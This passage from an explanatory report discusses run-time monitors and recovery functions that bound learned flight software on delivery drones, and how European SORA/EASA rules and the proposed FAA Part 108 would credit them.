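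The main reply to concerns about false alarms is that designers can try a harmless recovery first and use a destructive one only if the first fails. If a delivery drone hovers at the first alarm and cuts its motors only after crossing the limit, most false alarms delay it by a few seconds. With one false alarm per 1,000 flights, false alarms would lead to a loss only once in ten million flights, even if hovering failed once in 10,000 attempts.

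Designers can also reduce false alarms by having the monitor wait for three bad readings in a row. With readings 0.1 s apart, this adds 0.2 s to the delay and 3 m to the margin. It does not help if the error persists from one reading to the next, as with repeated camera images of a closure sign.

This reply is persuasive for a drone that can hover and has enough battery and a reliable position estimate. It is weaker for a fixed-wing drone, which has to keep moving, or when the fault that caused the alarm also affects the recovery. The learned function may also hand over control while the drone is in a steep bank or a fast descent, so engineers have to test the recovery from those states as well as from level flight.

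The safety assessment must therefore consider the harm that an unwanted recovery could do. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as less than catastrophic. On a drone, a switch that can cut the motors may need more rigorous development than the learned function's errors alone would justify.

### Credit under European rules

In the European Union, most drone operations beyond the low-risk category need authorisation based on a risk assessment. The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), written by JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. It combines the risk to people on the ground and the risk to other aircraft into a single level from I to VI, and higher levels require stronger evidence. JARUS published the current version, 2.5, in 2024, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it in 2025.

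SORA gives the clearest credit for a geographic limit. A ground buffer surrounds the permitted area in case the drone strays. Under the stricter containment requirements, software whose errors could directly take the drone beyond this buffer must follow a development standard that the authority recognises. If a separate, assured system stops the drone first, errors in the learned function no longer directly take it beyond the buffer. This credit does not cover collisions inside the permitted area, such as hitting a crane.

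For other dangers, the necessary rigour depends on the risk level. Torens and colleagues cite an EASA proposal for risk level IV that would require functions to meet level C of DO-178C if their failure would directly cause a loss of control. Run-time assurance can reduce the rigour required of the learned function, but the monitor must still meet the highest level the function would have required. At risk levels V and VI, the drone itself needs a type certificate.

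EASA's guidance on machine learning, published in 2024, focuses on how developers choose data, train a model and check the result. It also allows a monitor with a conventional backup to reduce the remaining risk. Bounding a learned function can therefore earn credit, but as an addition to evidence about its training, whereas under F3269 the safety argument could rest mostly on the monitor. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and it excludes reinforcement learning. A delivery drone that learned to fly by trial and error and flew without anyone supervising each decision would fall outside it on both counts. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation, which build on this guidance.

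The engineering societies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing aviation products that contain machine learning, but had not published it by mid-2025. The drafts covered models that finish learning before they enter service, so they would suit the example drone if it did not keep learning in flight. Unlike F3269, which covers the protection around the learned component, the standard covers the quality of the component itself. A bounded function could get credit indirectly, because aviation's general rules for system development, like ISO 26262 for cars, allow lower levels of rigour for components that protect one another, once the developer has dealt with common-cause failures.

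### The American rule for flight out of sight

In the United States, most companies need special permission to fly a drone beyond the operator's sight. In August 2025, the FAA proposed standing rules, known as Part 108, for such flights (FAA, 2025). According to Ryan (2026), the White House's regulatory office began reviewing the final version on 10 July 2026 and was still reviewing it on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline.

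Under the proposal, drones weighing up to 1,320 lb (about 600 kg) would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* explains that manufacturers would instead test their drones against industry standards. The design would have to address software and hardware reliability and safe operating limits, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). Whether a bounded learned function gets credit will therefore depend largely on which standards the FAA accepts. F3269 would be an obvious candidate, since ASTM wrote it for functions that are hard to certify by traditional means.

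The proposal would also limit the use of a person as the recovery function, a role F3269 allows a person to fill. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that staff would give the drone high-level commands through automated systems and would not steer it. Many operators objected that this removes human intervention as a last protection. If the FAA keeps this arrangement, manufacturers will need recovery functions that work without a pilot.

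Another provision would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones in many places, which affects what the monitor must detect. Ryan lists exceptions, including aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, and flights over the most densely populated areas. A monitor that relied on ADS-B alone would miss a helicopter landing at a city hospital without broadcasting, so a delivery drone nearby would need another way to detect it. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period on these right-of-way rules.
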